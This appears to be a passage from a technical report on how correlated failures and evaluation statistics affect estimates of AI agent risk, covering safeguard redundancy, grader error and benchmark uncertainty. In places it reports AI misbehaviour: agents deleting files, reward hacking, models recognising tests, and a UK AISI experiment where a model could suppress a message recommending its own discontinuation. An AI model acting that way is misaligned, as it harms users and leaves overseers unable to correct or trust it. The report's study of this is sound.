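Assuming independence makes a set of safeguards look better than it is when their misses are positively correlated. It has the opposite effect on an agent with several failure modes, where the question is how often at least one of them occurs:

$$P(\text{at least one}) = p_1 + p_2 - P(\text{both})$$

If the agent leaks a password in 1% of tasks and deletes a file in 1% of tasks, and the two failures are independent, the chance of at least one in a given task is 1.99%. A correlation of 0.3 lowers this to 1.69%, because more of the failures fall in the same tasks. Assuming independence would then overestimate the chance of at least one failure by about 18% and underestimate the chance of both by a factor of 31.

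If a system has ten failure modes with a 1% probability each, the chance that at least one occurs is 9.6% if they are independent, 1% if they always occur together and 10% if no two ever occur together. Adding the separate probabilities always gives a safe upper limit on the chance of at least one failure, and the limit is fairly tight if failures rarely coincide. When several safeguards must all fail for harm to occur, their separate failure rates guarantee only that the chance of this is no higher than the smallest rate, which is the same limit as for the most reliable safeguard alone.

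When either of two safeguards can block a command, a destructive command gets through only if both miss it, but a harmless command is blocked if either raises a false alarm. If the safeguards' misses are positively correlated, and so are their false alarms, the pair lets through more destructive commands than independence predicts but blocks fewer harmless ones.

### Inputs that are hard for every safeguard

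Safeguards built by separate teams can fail on the same inputs. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, a NASA memorandum, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) studied why this happens when several teams write the same program from one specification and the system takes a majority vote. For each input $x$, they defined $\theta(x)$ as the share of a whole population of programmers whose versions would fail on $x$. Later writers call this the difficulty of the input.

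The model is generous about separate development. It treats each version as a random draw from everything that the population might write, so for any given input two versions fail independently, and both fail with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaging over the inputs that occur in use gives

$$P(\text{both}) = E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

The first term is the probability that the versions would fail together if their failures were independent, and the variance can only add to it. Eckhardt and Lee proved that versions fail independently only if almost every input is equally difficult.

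Suppose the two safeguards miss only commands that are hard to recognise, which make up a tenth of destructive commands, and each independently misses 10% of those. Each safeguard still misses 1% of destructive commands overall, but both miss 10% × 10% of a tenth, which is 0.1%, ten times the 0.01% expected if their failures were independent across all destructive commands. A command that one safeguard has missed must be a hard one, so the other has a 10% chance of missing it rather than 1%. The joint rate rises further if the misses are concentrated in fewer commands. If each safeguard independently misses half of the hardest 2% of commands and nothing else, the separate rates are still 1%, but the joint rate is 0.5%.

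*Modeling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an invented example with five possible inputs and four possible programs. One input accounts for 99% of use, and no program fails on it. A randomly chosen program fails 0.58% of the time, and a random pair fails together 0.37% of the time. If the failures were independent, the pair would fail together only 0.003% of the time. All the failures come from the remaining 1% of use, which includes an input on which a randomly chosen program has a 70% chance of failing.

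These results are averages over all the versions that developers might have produced, so a particular pair may do much better or worse. Littlewood and colleagues also point out that estimating $\theta(x)$ would take many independently written versions of a program, which real projects never have. AI has made such versions easier to produce. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) reports 429 inputs on which at least two agent-written versions failed, compared with about 115 expected if the versions failed independently.

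*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) applies the difficulty model to one AI writing software and another checking it. The probability that the builder introduces a flaw and the probability that the checker misses it both vary with the situation. If both rise with the same difficulty, their covariance cannot be negative, so the probability that a flaw escapes is at least the product of the two average rates. Buying the checker from another vendor may not help much, because the two models may have been trained on overlapping public text and may therefore fail on the same problems.

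### Conditions that components share

Dependence can also arise between components that are identical and fail at random. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) describes a hardware model that Hughes published in 1987. Its example is an emergency cooling system that needs one of its two pumps to start. If one pump fails to start, the conditions are probably stressful for pumps of that type, so the other is more likely to fail too. In the extreme case, each set of conditions makes either every pump fail or none, and the second pump doesn't make the system more reliable. The formula is the same as Eckhardt and Lee's, but with the variance taken over environments instead of inputs.

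This makes dependence easy to miss in a test. Suppose each of the two safeguards misses 0.5% of destructive commands when users write in English and 5.5% when they write in other languages, and a tenth of the commands come from users writing in other languages. Within each group, the misses are independent. A developer who tests only in English would correctly measure a joint miss rate of 0.0025% for English, as independence predicts. Across all users, each safeguard misses 1% and both miss 0.0325%, more than three times the 0.01% that independence would predict. The English data could not reveal this dependence because it comes from the difference between the two environments.

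Knowing the environment removes this kind of dependence. A developer who reports separate failure rates for English and other languages can multiply the rates within each group and then average the products. Pooling the results before multiplying gives the wrong answer.

### Designs that fail on different inputs

If safeguards fail together because they find the same inputs hard, a developer can look for safeguards that find different inputs hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the difficulty model to versions that developers build by deliberately different methods, such as different programming languages or testing regimes. Each method has its own difficulty function, and

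$$P(\text{both}) = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, so two safeguards built in different ways can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Suppose safeguard A misses 10% of destructive commands buried in long scripts, safeguard B misses 10% of those disguised as routine maintenance, and neither misses anything else. If each kind makes up a tenth of destructive commands and no command is of both kinds, each safeguard misses 1% of destructive commands, and they never miss the same one.

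A developer cannot just assume a negative covariance, though. Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify the assumption for a real application, and thought it might be only a mathematical curiosity. A positive but smaller covariance is a more realistic hope. For any two methods A and B, the joint failure rate of a mixed pair is at most the average of the rates for two As and two Bs, since $\theta_A\theta_B \le (\theta_A^2+\theta_B^2)/2$ for every input.

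A mixed pair can still be worse than two safeguards of type A if B is poor enough. Suppose A is the same as in the example, but B now misses 15% of the commands that are hard for A and 50% of all others. Their difficulties are negatively correlated, yet 0.15% of commands get past both safeguards, compared with only 0.1% for two separately built safeguards of type A. The effect of mixing methods is even less predictable in voting systems. Littlewood and colleagues note that when two out of three versions must be right, mixing methods can make the system worse than using one method throughout, even if all the methods are equally reliable on average.

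### Common causes and the beta factor

Hard inputs and bad conditions make several failures more likely, but each component still has its own chance of working. A common cause makes them all fail at once, as when PocketOS kept its backups on the same volume as its live data. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes two supposedly separate checks in software for processing a satellite catalogue. Both imported the same table of constants, so they could never disagree about an object's status code, and comparing them could not reveal an error in the table. The errors were found only on a second pass, partly by reading the catalogue's own definitions.

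Reliability engineers often describe common causes with a single number. In the beta-factor model, each component fails with total probability $Q$, and a fraction $\beta$ of those failures comes from a cause that disables every component. The rest are independent. For two components,

$$P(\text{both}) \approx \beta Q + \big((1-\beta)Q\big)^2$$

With $Q = 1\%$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the common cause contributes 0.1% and the independent failures 0.0081%, so the total is about 0.108%. This is close to the 0.1% from the example in which a tenth of commands were hard. A test of two safeguards could hardly distinguish the two explanations, but they give very different forecasts for a third:

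| Each safeguard misses 1% | Two miss together | Three miss together |
|---|---|---|
| Independent misses | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| Misses only on a hard tenth of commands | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Beta-factor model, $\beta = 0.1$ | 0.108% | 0.1% |

A third safeguard of the same kind cuts the joint failure rate tenfold if the safeguards fail together only because the commands are hard. If they fail together because of a common cause, a third safeguard barely lowers the rate, and the developer would do better to remove the cause.

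Littlewood cites hardware data in which $\beta$ lay between 0.07 and 0.4. He also cites the example of a system that needs two of its three components to work and may fail at most once in 1,000 demands. Each component could fail on 1.8% of demands if failures were independent, but would have to fail on less than 0.5% with realistic common causes.

Littlewood also doubts that $\beta$ stays constant as components improve. Suppose a developer removes nine tenths of each safeguard's independent failures and none of the common ones. Each safeguard's miss rate falls from 1% to 0.19%. If $\beta$ were still 0.1, the joint rate would be about 0.019%. Instead it stays at about 0.1%, because the common failures remain and now make up more than half of each safeguard's misses. Littlewood found little hard evidence on which faults improvement removes, so a $\beta$ measured on one version of a safeguard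 may be inaccurate for the next.

### Many copies of one model

A company may run 1,000 copies of the same agent, each with a 1% chance of failing on a given day. The expected number of failures is ten a day whether or not the copies fail together, because expected values add regardless of dependence. But if every pair among $n$ copies has correlation $\rho$, the variance of the daily number of failures is $1+(n-1)\rho$ times what it would be with independent copies. This is the same design effect as for related tests. With independent copies, the standard deviation is about 3, so there are between four and sixteen failures on nearly every day. With $\rho = 0.05$, the design effect is about 51 and the standard deviation is about 22, more than twice the average.

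A standard deviation larger than the average means many days with few or no failures and a few days with very many. Under the beta-binomial model, the company has about a 47% chance of seeing no failures on a given day. If the copies were independent, a day without failures would happen about once in 23,000 days. The beta-binomial model also gives a more than 5% chance of 50 or more failures in a day, which would practically never happen with independent copies. Another model with the same correlation would give the same standard deviation but different percentages.

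Running more copies does not average out correlated failures. A million independent copies would have 10,000 failures on average, with a standard deviation of about 100, but at a correlation of $\rho = 0.05$ the standard deviation is about 22,000. For the same reason, a day's record from 1,000 copies with this correlation has an effective sample size of only about 20, so a day without failures is weak evidence that the agent is safe. Correlation also means that an insurer cannot rely on many small customers to balance each other out.

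### Two components with one unknown rate

Components can be dependent even if nothing physical connects them, because the evidence about them is shared. Suppose two identical safeguards miss commands independently at the same rate, but nobody knows that rate. It is 0.1% with probability 90% and 9.1% with probability 10%, which averages 1%. The probability that both miss the next destructive command is

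$$0.9 \times (0.1\%)^2 + 0.1 \times (9.1\%)^2 \approx 0.083\%$$

This is eight times the square of the average rate. For three such safeguards the probability is 75 times the independent figure.

Apostolakis and Kaplan described this effect in 1981, and the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) now calls it the state-of-knowledge correlation. Its 2013 draft *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, where PRAs are probabilistic risk assessments, explains it with two valves in parallel. If engineers estimate the failure probability $X$ of both valves from the same data, the chance that both fail is

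$$E[X^2] = (E[X])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(X)$$

This is the same as Eckhardt and Lee's equation, except that the variance now measures uncertainty about the failure rate, which more testing would reduce. With enough testing, the joint rate in the example would turn out to be either one in a million or 0.83%, never 0.083%.

The effect depends mainly on how many failures the engineers have seen. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the chance that both components fail is about double the square of the average failure rate with a uniform prior, and about triple with the Jeffreys prior. After 100 observed failures, it is about 1% higher than the square.

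Analysts usually handle this by simulation. In each run, they draw one value from the distribution for the shared rate and use it for every component that depends on that rate. Drawing a separate value for each component would treat the components as independent, and would understate both the average risk and the uncertainty around it. Large risk models also drop combinations of failures whose probability falls below a cut-off, and the NRC warns that an analyst who ignores the shared rate may drop combinations that belong in the model. It also stresses that correcting for common causes does not correct for the shared rate, or vice versa. Two safeguards that run the same AI model may need both corrections.

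### Fault trees, Bayesian networks and copulas

Standard tools for combining failure probabilities require analysts to specify how the failures depend on each other. A fault tree traces an accident back through "and" and "or" gates to basic events. The simplest calculation multiplies the probabilities at each "and" gate, which is correct only for independent events. An analyst can add a common cause as a separate basic event that feeds several branches. *Correlation model to analyze dependent failures for probabilistic risk assessment* instead assigns a correlation coefficient to each pair of events, which determines how often two events occur together but not how often three do.

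A Bayesian network represents conditions and failures as points joined by arrows, with a table of probabilities for each failure given the conditions that influence it. For the two safeguards, one point would represent whether a command belongs to the hard tenth, and arrows would lead from it to a point for each safeguard's miss. The network would give the joint miss rate of 0.1%. It would also show that a miss by one safeguard raises the probability that the command is hard from 10% to 100%.

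Copulas suit quantities on a continuous scale, such as costs or delays. By Sklar's theorem, any joint distribution $F$ equals a function $C$, the copula, applied to the separate distributions:

$$F(x_1, \dots, x_n) = C\big(F_1(x_1), \dots, F_n(x_n)\big)$$

Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, proposes copulas for modelling workflows in which AI replaces some of the steps. An analyst can change the distribution for one step, or the way the steps depend on each other, without changing the rest of the model.

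The choice of copula matters most for rare events. Suppose two safeguards each give every command a suspicion score and miss the 1% of destructive commands with the lowest scores. Two common copula families, the Gaussian and the Clayton, can both describe scores with the same moderate association (a Kendall's tau of one third, a measure of how often two scores rise and fall together). The probability that both safeguards miss a destructive command is about 0.13% under the Gaussian copula and about 0.50% under the Clayton copula. Both families may fit scores in the middle of the range reasonably well, and a developer would need many misses to tell which one describes the lowest 1%.

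## Studies that repeat the same test

The formulas for combining failures use measured rates, which change when someone repeats the test. The nonprofit METR runs AI agents six times on every task. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that an agent running on GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again may help with a task in the mixed group, but it won't help with one the agent always fails.

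Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out the statistics for such tests at a time when most developers published scores without any margin of error. Imagine running a model endlessly on one question. It would get some share $x$ of the runs right, and each single run would scatter around that share with a variance $\sigma^2$. A test with $n$ questions and $K$ runs of each has an average score with variance

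$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(x) + E[\sigma^2]/K}{n}$$

Running each question more times reduces only the second term. In Miller's example, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, running each question twice instead of once cuts the variance by a third. Running each question four times cuts it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

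The split matters even more for rare failures. An agent might lose data in 1% of its runs because it always loses data on one task in 100 and never on the others. Repeating the tasks then adds no information to the first run. If the agent instead has a 1% chance of losing data on each task, ten runs of 100 tasks give as much information as one run of 1,000 different tasks. A developer can get a first idea of which case is closer to the truth by rerunning the tasks that failed.

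Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier scores. Suppose a model's chance of answering a true/false question correctly is spread evenly across questions from one third to 1, for an average score of 67%. At temperature zero the model always gives its likelier answer, so it correctly answers every question on which its chance was above one half. The score rises to 75%, and the variance between questions grows about fivefold. Lowering the temperature can also hide rare failures. An agent that picks a destructive command 5% of the time at some step will never pick it at temperature zero, so the test will make it look safe to users who run it at the normal setting.

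### A fixed set of questions and the population behind it

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes two quantities that developers often report as one. *New Report*, NIST's summary of its February 2026 publication AI 800-3, defines benchmark accuracy as a model's performance on the questions in a test, and generalized accuracy as the model's performance on the wider population of similar questions.

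Suppose a developer runs 100 tasks ten times each and sees no data loss. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.3% per run on the rate of data loss for those 100 tasks. For the population the tasks came from, the limit could be as high as 3%, because if every task is either always safe or always unsafe, the developer has only 100 independent results. The higher limit is the relevant one for customers, because they bring their own tasks.

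NIST analysed 22 AI models on three benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the usual formula gave intervals that were too wide for benchmark accuracy, because it allows for random variation in the choice of questions even though the benchmark's questions are fixed. Intervals for generalized accuracy, meaning accuracy on the wider population of questions, have to include that variation, so two models may differ significantly on the benchmark but not on the population. NIST narrowed the intervals for generalized accuracy with a mixed model, which estimates a difficulty for each question and an ability for each AI model but requires more assumptions.

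The mixed model also separates the two kinds of variation in Miller's formula. The tested models averaged about 83% on two groups of questions, one about simple tables of data and one about whether logical arguments are valid. Their success varied more between table questions than between logic questions, but repeated runs of the same question gave more consistent results for tables than for logic. An evaluator with money for more testing should therefore write new table questions, but could reasonably spend more of it on rerunning the logic questions.

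Generalized accuracy depends on an assumed population of questions that nobody can check and that Miller calls hypothetical and unseen. Benchmark writers seldom draw their questions at random from any population, so the wider interval holds for whatever questions the benchmark happens to represent.

Questions also come in groups, which reduces the effective sample size. Miller measured this effect on results from Anthropic models. On DROP, a reading test with more than 9,000 questions about some 600 passages, the correct standard error, which accounts for the grouping, was 3.05 times the one that treats the questions as independent, so the test was about as precise as one with 1,000 independent questions. On two other tests the ratios were 1.88 and 1.10. Miller concluded that the intervals Meta had published for its Llama 3 models on reading tests were probably too narrow.

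### Pooling small groups of tests

Miller's formulas need a fair amount of data, and tests of agents can be expensive. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, put the minimum at roughly 20 to 30 results per group and note that a single task in some benchmarks can cost hundreds of dollars. They propose hierarchical Bayesian models, which estimate all the groups together. In a simple version, the success rate $p_j$ in group $j$ follows

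$$\ln\frac{p_j}{1-p_j} \sim \text{Normal}(\mu, \sigma)$$

The data determine the common centre $\mu$, the spread $\sigma$ and the separate rates together. If the groups have similar results, the estimate of $\sigma$ is small, and the estimate for a group with few results moves towards the centre, while the estimate for a group with many results stays close to its own observed rate.

A hierarchical model can give a much more precise estimate when the groups really are alike. If an agent completes five tasks of one kind without losing data, those tasks alone leave a loss rate of up to 45% possible. If the agent has lost data in 1% to 3% of tasks in each of 19 other kinds of work, the model will put the rate for the twentieth near 2%. But that estimate would be badly wrong if the twentieth kind were like the file management tasks on which Claude Code deleted files, because the five tasks would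 have little weight against the evidence from the other 19.

Luettgau and colleagues applied their method to 1,257 coding answers and 6,768 reasoning answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A plain average gives reasoning 84% of the weight because it had more questions. The hierarchical model put the overall score midway between the coding and reasoning scores, with an interval wide enough to include both. They consider this a correction, and it does stop the number of questions from deciding the result. But whether the midpoint is right depends on how much coding and reasoning the users want, which no statistical model can work out from the test results.

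### Results close to a threshold

Luettgau and colleagues consider how a developer should apply a rule that treats a model as worrying once it answers 25% of a benchmark correctly. Hardly anyone would call 24.9% harmless and 25.1% dangerous, but a point estimate only lets the developer check which side of 25% it falls on. With a distribution, the developer can estimate the probability that the model's true rate is above 25% and decide whether that probability is too high. For example, if a model answers 44 of 200 questions correctly (22%), a uniform prior gives roughly a one in six chance that its true rate is above 25%.

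*Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) measures how far apart a model's internal activations are for harmful and harmless prompts, in standard deviations. A model passes if its score is above 3.5. Messenger scored 14 models on three concepts, using 16 pairs of prompts for each, and resampled the pairs 1,000 times to compute 95% intervals. The interval included 3.5 in 26 of the 42 results (62%). Six of the seven models with ordinary safety training passed on the harmful-content score, but only two of them would pass if the lower end of the interval had to be above 3.5.

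One score, 8.37 for a small Llama model, lies above its own interval of 3.64 to 7.95. The method looks for the direction that best separates the prompts it is given, so the point estimate tends to be too high.

These scores are not failure rates, and more prompts would not change that. Messenger also sent each model 20 harmful requests. Two models whose safety training others had deliberately undone passed the threshold, with scores of 4.54 and 5.45, but complied with 100% and 97% of the requests. In the second, the internal separation was intact, so a larger test would probably have confirmed the pass. Twenty requests are also too few to estimate the safest model's compliance rate precisely. It complied with the equivalent of one request, or 5%, and an exact interval for one in 20 runs from 0.1% to 25%.

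### How long a task a model can complete

METR summarises a model's ability as a time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that the model is predicted to complete half the time. METR fits a curve in which the chance of success $P$ falls with the human time $t$:

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta\,(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)$$

Here $h$ is the horizon and $\beta$ is how steeply success falls each time the task length doubles. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

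The upper end is more uncertain because METR can locate the 50% point only with tasks that the model often fails. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. METR (2026) had just enlarged that suite from 170 to 228 tasks, but only 31 would take a person eight hours or more. Suppose a model completes 70% of eight-hour tasks and $\beta$ is 0.6. The 50% point is then about 21 hours. If the true share at eight hours were 60%, it would be 13 hours, and if the share were 80%, it would be 40 hours. With 31 tasks, the margin of error on a 70% success rate is about 16 percentage points, so the data are compatible with both 60% and 80%. The lower end is more certain because the suite has many shorter tasks, and a model that completes most of them cannot have a very short horizon.

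The human times are uncertain too. For many of the long tasks, METR has no timed human attempts and relies on an estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, included this uncertainty in the calculation, which widened the intervals by 14%. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The estimate of how fast horizons double changed by less than 10% in every variation, so the trend is much better established than any single model's horizon. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questioned the straight line in the formula. Using the 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, Fithian found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

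METR's intervals describe how much an estimate would vary with an entirely new set of tasks of the same kind. When METR (2026) changed part of its suite, the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, a change the intervals don't cover.

Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, adds tasks that would take people far longer and some that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

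A time horizon measured at 50% reliability gives little information about rare failures. METR does not report a horizon for 99% success because measuring one would take many more tasks and a few broken tasks would distort the result. If a model fails 1% of the time, one broken task in every 100 that is scored as a failure would about double the measured failure rate.

### Errors by the grader

Graders create the same problem as broken tasks. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) notes that in automated tests the grader is often a language model. Its errors are of two kinds, and an overall accuracy figure hides the difference. Sensitivity ($Se$) is the share of real failures that the grader flags, and specificity ($Sp$) is the share of clean runs that it passes. If the true failure rate is $p$, the grader will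 flag a share

$$q = Se\,p + (1-Sp)(1-p)$$

of the runs. Solving for $p$ gives the correction that epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests:

$$p = \frac{q + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

If a grader has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.99, an observed failure rate of 2% implies a true rate of $0.01/0.69$, or about 1.4%. At a true rate of 0.1%, the grader would flag about 10.7 runs in 1,000, of which 0.7 would be real failures, so about 93% of the flags would be false alarms. An observed rate below 1% gives a negative estimate of the true rate, which means false alarms alone would account for all the flags.

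The correction needs accurate values of $Se$ and $Sp$, and its result is less certain than the observed rate suggests. If the 2% came from 20 flags in 1,000 runs, the interval for $q$ runs from 1.2% to 3.1%, and the corrected rate could be between 0.3% and 3.0%. This range assumes that the specificity is known exactly. Suppose the developer measured it on 200 runs that people had confirmed as clean, and the grader wrongly flagged two. The interval for the false-alarm rate then runs from 0.1% to 3.6%. For the same 20 flags, the corrected rate is 2.7% at the low end of that interval and zero at the high end.

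People can remove most false alarms by reading the flagged runs. METR does this for reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies the scoring program without doing the task. Language models, keyword searches and staff flag suspicious runs, and several human reviewers then decide whether to change the score. But nobody reviews the failures that the search missed. If 0.1% of runs fail and the search catches 70% of those failures, a reviewer would have to read about 3,300 unflagged runs, on average, to find one missed failure. Repeating the test doesn't help, because a grader that misses one kind of damage will probably miss it in every run.

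### Comparing two models on the same questions

People often compare two models by checking whether their intervals overlap. Luettgau and colleagues recommend such a rule for credible intervals. They treat separate intervals as evidence that the models differ, partly overlapping intervals as inconclusive, and one interval wholly inside the other as evidence that the models perform equally well. The last part fails when one test is small. If one model passes 5 of 10 tasks and another passes 500 of 1,000, a uniform prior gives intervals of 23% to 77% and 47% to 53%. The second interval lies inside the first, but the first model's true pass rate could easily be 30% or 70%.

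Partial overlap can hide a clear difference, as Miller's invented models Galleon and Dreadnought show. On 5,000 maths questions, Galleon scores 65.5% and Dreadnought 63.0%. Their separate intervals, about 64.2% to 66.8% and 61.7% to 64.3%, overlap slightly. But both models answered the same questions, and they tended to find the same ones hard. The standard error of the difference is

$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2\,\rho\,SE_A\,SE_B}$$

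where $\rho$ is the correlation between their scores on each question. With $\rho = 0.5$, Galleon's lead of 2.5 points has an interval from 1.2 to 3.8 points, well clear of zero. Asking for separate intervals would require a gap about twice as large as this test needs.

Allowing for the grouping of questions can have the opposite effect, making an apparently clear lead uncertain. Dreadnought leads by 2.7 points on 2,500 school maths questions, which are 250 problems in ten languages. Treating all 2,500 as independent would put the lead between about 0.2 and 5.2 points, even without pairing. Miller's paired interval, which allows for the grouping, runs from −0.7 to 6.1 points, so the test can't show which model is better. Dreadnought also leads on a third test, of 164 programming questions, but that lead is within the margin of error too.

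When failures are rare, the overlap between the tasks that two versions fail can matter more than the totals. Suppose an old version of the coding agent loses data on 20 of 1,000 tasks and a new version on 10. The separate intervals, 1.2% to 3.1% and 0.5% to 1.8%, overlap. If the new version failed only on tasks that the old one also failed, the results changed on ten tasks, all for the better. If there were no real difference between the versions, a result this lopsided would occur about once in 500 comparisons. If the two versions failed on entirely different tasks, 20 tasks improved and 10 got worse, which would happen by chance about one time in ten. Readers can't tell these cases apart if the developer publishes only the failure rates of 2% and 1%.

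Pairing also reduces the number of tests needed. Miller calculates that detecting a three-point difference 80% of the time takes about 969 questions, assuming a correlation of 0.5 and no randomness in the answers. When answers vary randomly and there are 198 questions, the smallest reliably detectable difference is 13.2 points, or 7.5 if each model answers every question ten times. Comparing small failure rates takes far more tests. Detecting a fall in the rate of data loss from 0.2% to 0.1% takes about 23,500 tasks if the two versions fail on unrelated tasks, and about 7,900 if the new version fails only where the old one did.

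Repeating a test gives a more precise estimate only for the environment of that test. A hundred runs of each code-writing task would not have revealed Claude Code's deletions in file-management work. Repetition also cannot expose a condition that all the runs share, such as a model's recognition that it is being tested.

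## Studies that change the environment

Suppose an agent fails on 0.1% of easy tasks and 2% of hard ones. A developer tests it on 10,000 tasks, a tenth of them hard, and records 29 failures. The estimated failure rate is 0.29%, with a 95% interval from 0.19% to 0.42%. But 40% of customers' tasks are hard, so the agent's failure rate for customers is 0.86%, about twice the upper limit. Testing a million tasks with the same mix would narrow the interval to 0.28%–0.30%, but the estimate would be just as far from the customers' rate.

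### Reweighting the results

The failure rate for any mix of tasks is a weighted average:

$$p = \sum_e w_e\,p_e$$

Here $w_e$ is the share of tasks that come from environment $e$, and $p_e$ is the failure rate there. A developer who records the easy and hard results separately can recalculate the total for each customer's mix. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives the example of a program that classifies photographs of cats and dogs and gets 95% of the cats and 85% of the dogs right. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs will measure 94% accuracy, and one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs will measure 86%. Wiesbrock puts the ratio of dogs to cats in Germany at about 3:4, and either tester could reweight their results to that ratio and get 90.7%.

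Reweighting makes the estimate less precise. The interval around 0.86% runs from about 0.5% to 1.2%, three times as wide as the original one, because almost all the uncertainty comes from the 1,000 hard tasks. A developer who knew the customers' mix in advance would get the narrowest interval by making about three quarters of the test tasks hard, which would more than halve the width. If nobody knows the mix, the customers' rate could be anywhere between 0.1% and 2%. Both the estimate and this range assume that the customers' hard tasks resemble the hard tasks in the test. If the agent fails on 4% of the customers' hard tasks, the overall rate is 1.66% rather than 0.86%.

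### A range for an untested environment

Reweighting needs a measured rate for every environment. For a new environment, a developer can calculate a prediction interval from the differences between the environments already tested:

$$\bar{x} \pm t\sqrt{\tau^2 + SE^2}$$

Each $x$ is the log-odds of failure in one environment, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and $\bar{x}$ is their average. The standard deviation of the true log-odds across environments is $\tau$, and $SE$ is the standard error of $\bar{x}$. The multiplier $t$ is about 2.8 for five environments and close to 2 for many. Working in log-odds keeps the limits between 0 and 100%, unlike the earlier rough calculation for Claude Code.

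Suppose a developer has measured failure rates of 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1% and 2% in five environments, each with negligible sampling error. The average on the log-odds scale corresponds to 0.46%, and the standard deviation between environments on that scale, $\tau$, is about 1.2. The 95% confidence interval for the average runs from 0.1% to 2%, and the 95% prediction interval for a sixth environment runs from 0.01% to 15%. With 20 environments and the same spread, the confidence interval would shrink to 0.26%–0.81%, but the prediction interval would still run from 0.03% to 5.8%. Testing more environments would not narrow the prediction interval beyond about 0.04%–4.7%, because the environments themselves differ.

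Each measured rate also has sampling error, which makes the environments look more different than they are. With 1,000 tasks in each environment and a rate of 0.46%, chance alone would spread the measured log-odds by about 0.5. The hierarchical models that Luettgau and colleagues recommend separate sampling error from real differences between environments, and they can handle environments with no observed failures, where the measured log-odds are undefined.

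An interval estimated from several tested environments is valid for a new environment only if the new one comes from the same population. Tests on five kinds of office work can give a range for the failure rate on a sixth kind, but they provide hardly any information about the failure rate in a hospital.

### A sepsis predictor in other hospitals

Epic Systems, whose software stores patient records for many American hospitals, sells a program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported a probability between 0.76 and 0.83 that the program rates a random patient who develops sepsis above a random patient who doesn't; guessing would give 0.5. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) found a probability of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays at the University of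 Michigan's health system. At the alert threshold examined in the study, the program missed 67% of the patients with sepsis while raising an alert in 18% of all stays.

Part of the gap may be due to different definitions of sepsis, since Epic identified cases from billing codes and the Michigan researchers used clinical criteria. The patients and the hospital's routines also differed. A study at one site can't separate these causes or show how much the score's performance varies between hospitals.

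Lyons and colleagues (2023) measured the same program at nine hospitals in one network and found scores from 0.55 to 0.73. It did worse at hospitals where sepsis was more common and patients had more other illnesses. Epic's figures were above this range, and Michigan's was near the middle. Performance can also change within a hospital. Wong and colleagues found that the program's daily alerts at 24 hospitals rose by 43% at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, although the number of patients fell by 35%.

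### Experiments that vary the conditions

Researchers can change one condition of an AI system's environment and leave the rest alone, whereas hospitals differ in many ways at once. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reports the largest experiment of this kind. The researchers built 11 simulated workplaces where a model could do something that people would disapprove of. In one, a model sorting messages for a chief executive could suppress a message that recommended discontinuing the model. The researchers varied 12 factors, including whether the model had a stated goal, whether people would review its actions, and the date. Each run used a random value for every factor and so provided evidence about all of them. The experiment included 628,653 runs on 23 models.

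UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* measures effects as odds ratios. A rise in the failure rate from 1% to 2% therefore counts as about the same effect as a rise from 33% to 50%, since both about double the odds of failure. Giving the model a goal and setting its aims against those of the people in the scenario were among the largest influences, and each changed the odds by a factor of roughly 1.5. Telling the model not to do things that people would disapprove of, or telling it to consult them, also had a large effect. Changing the name of the tag that marked the model's reasoning had almost no effect.

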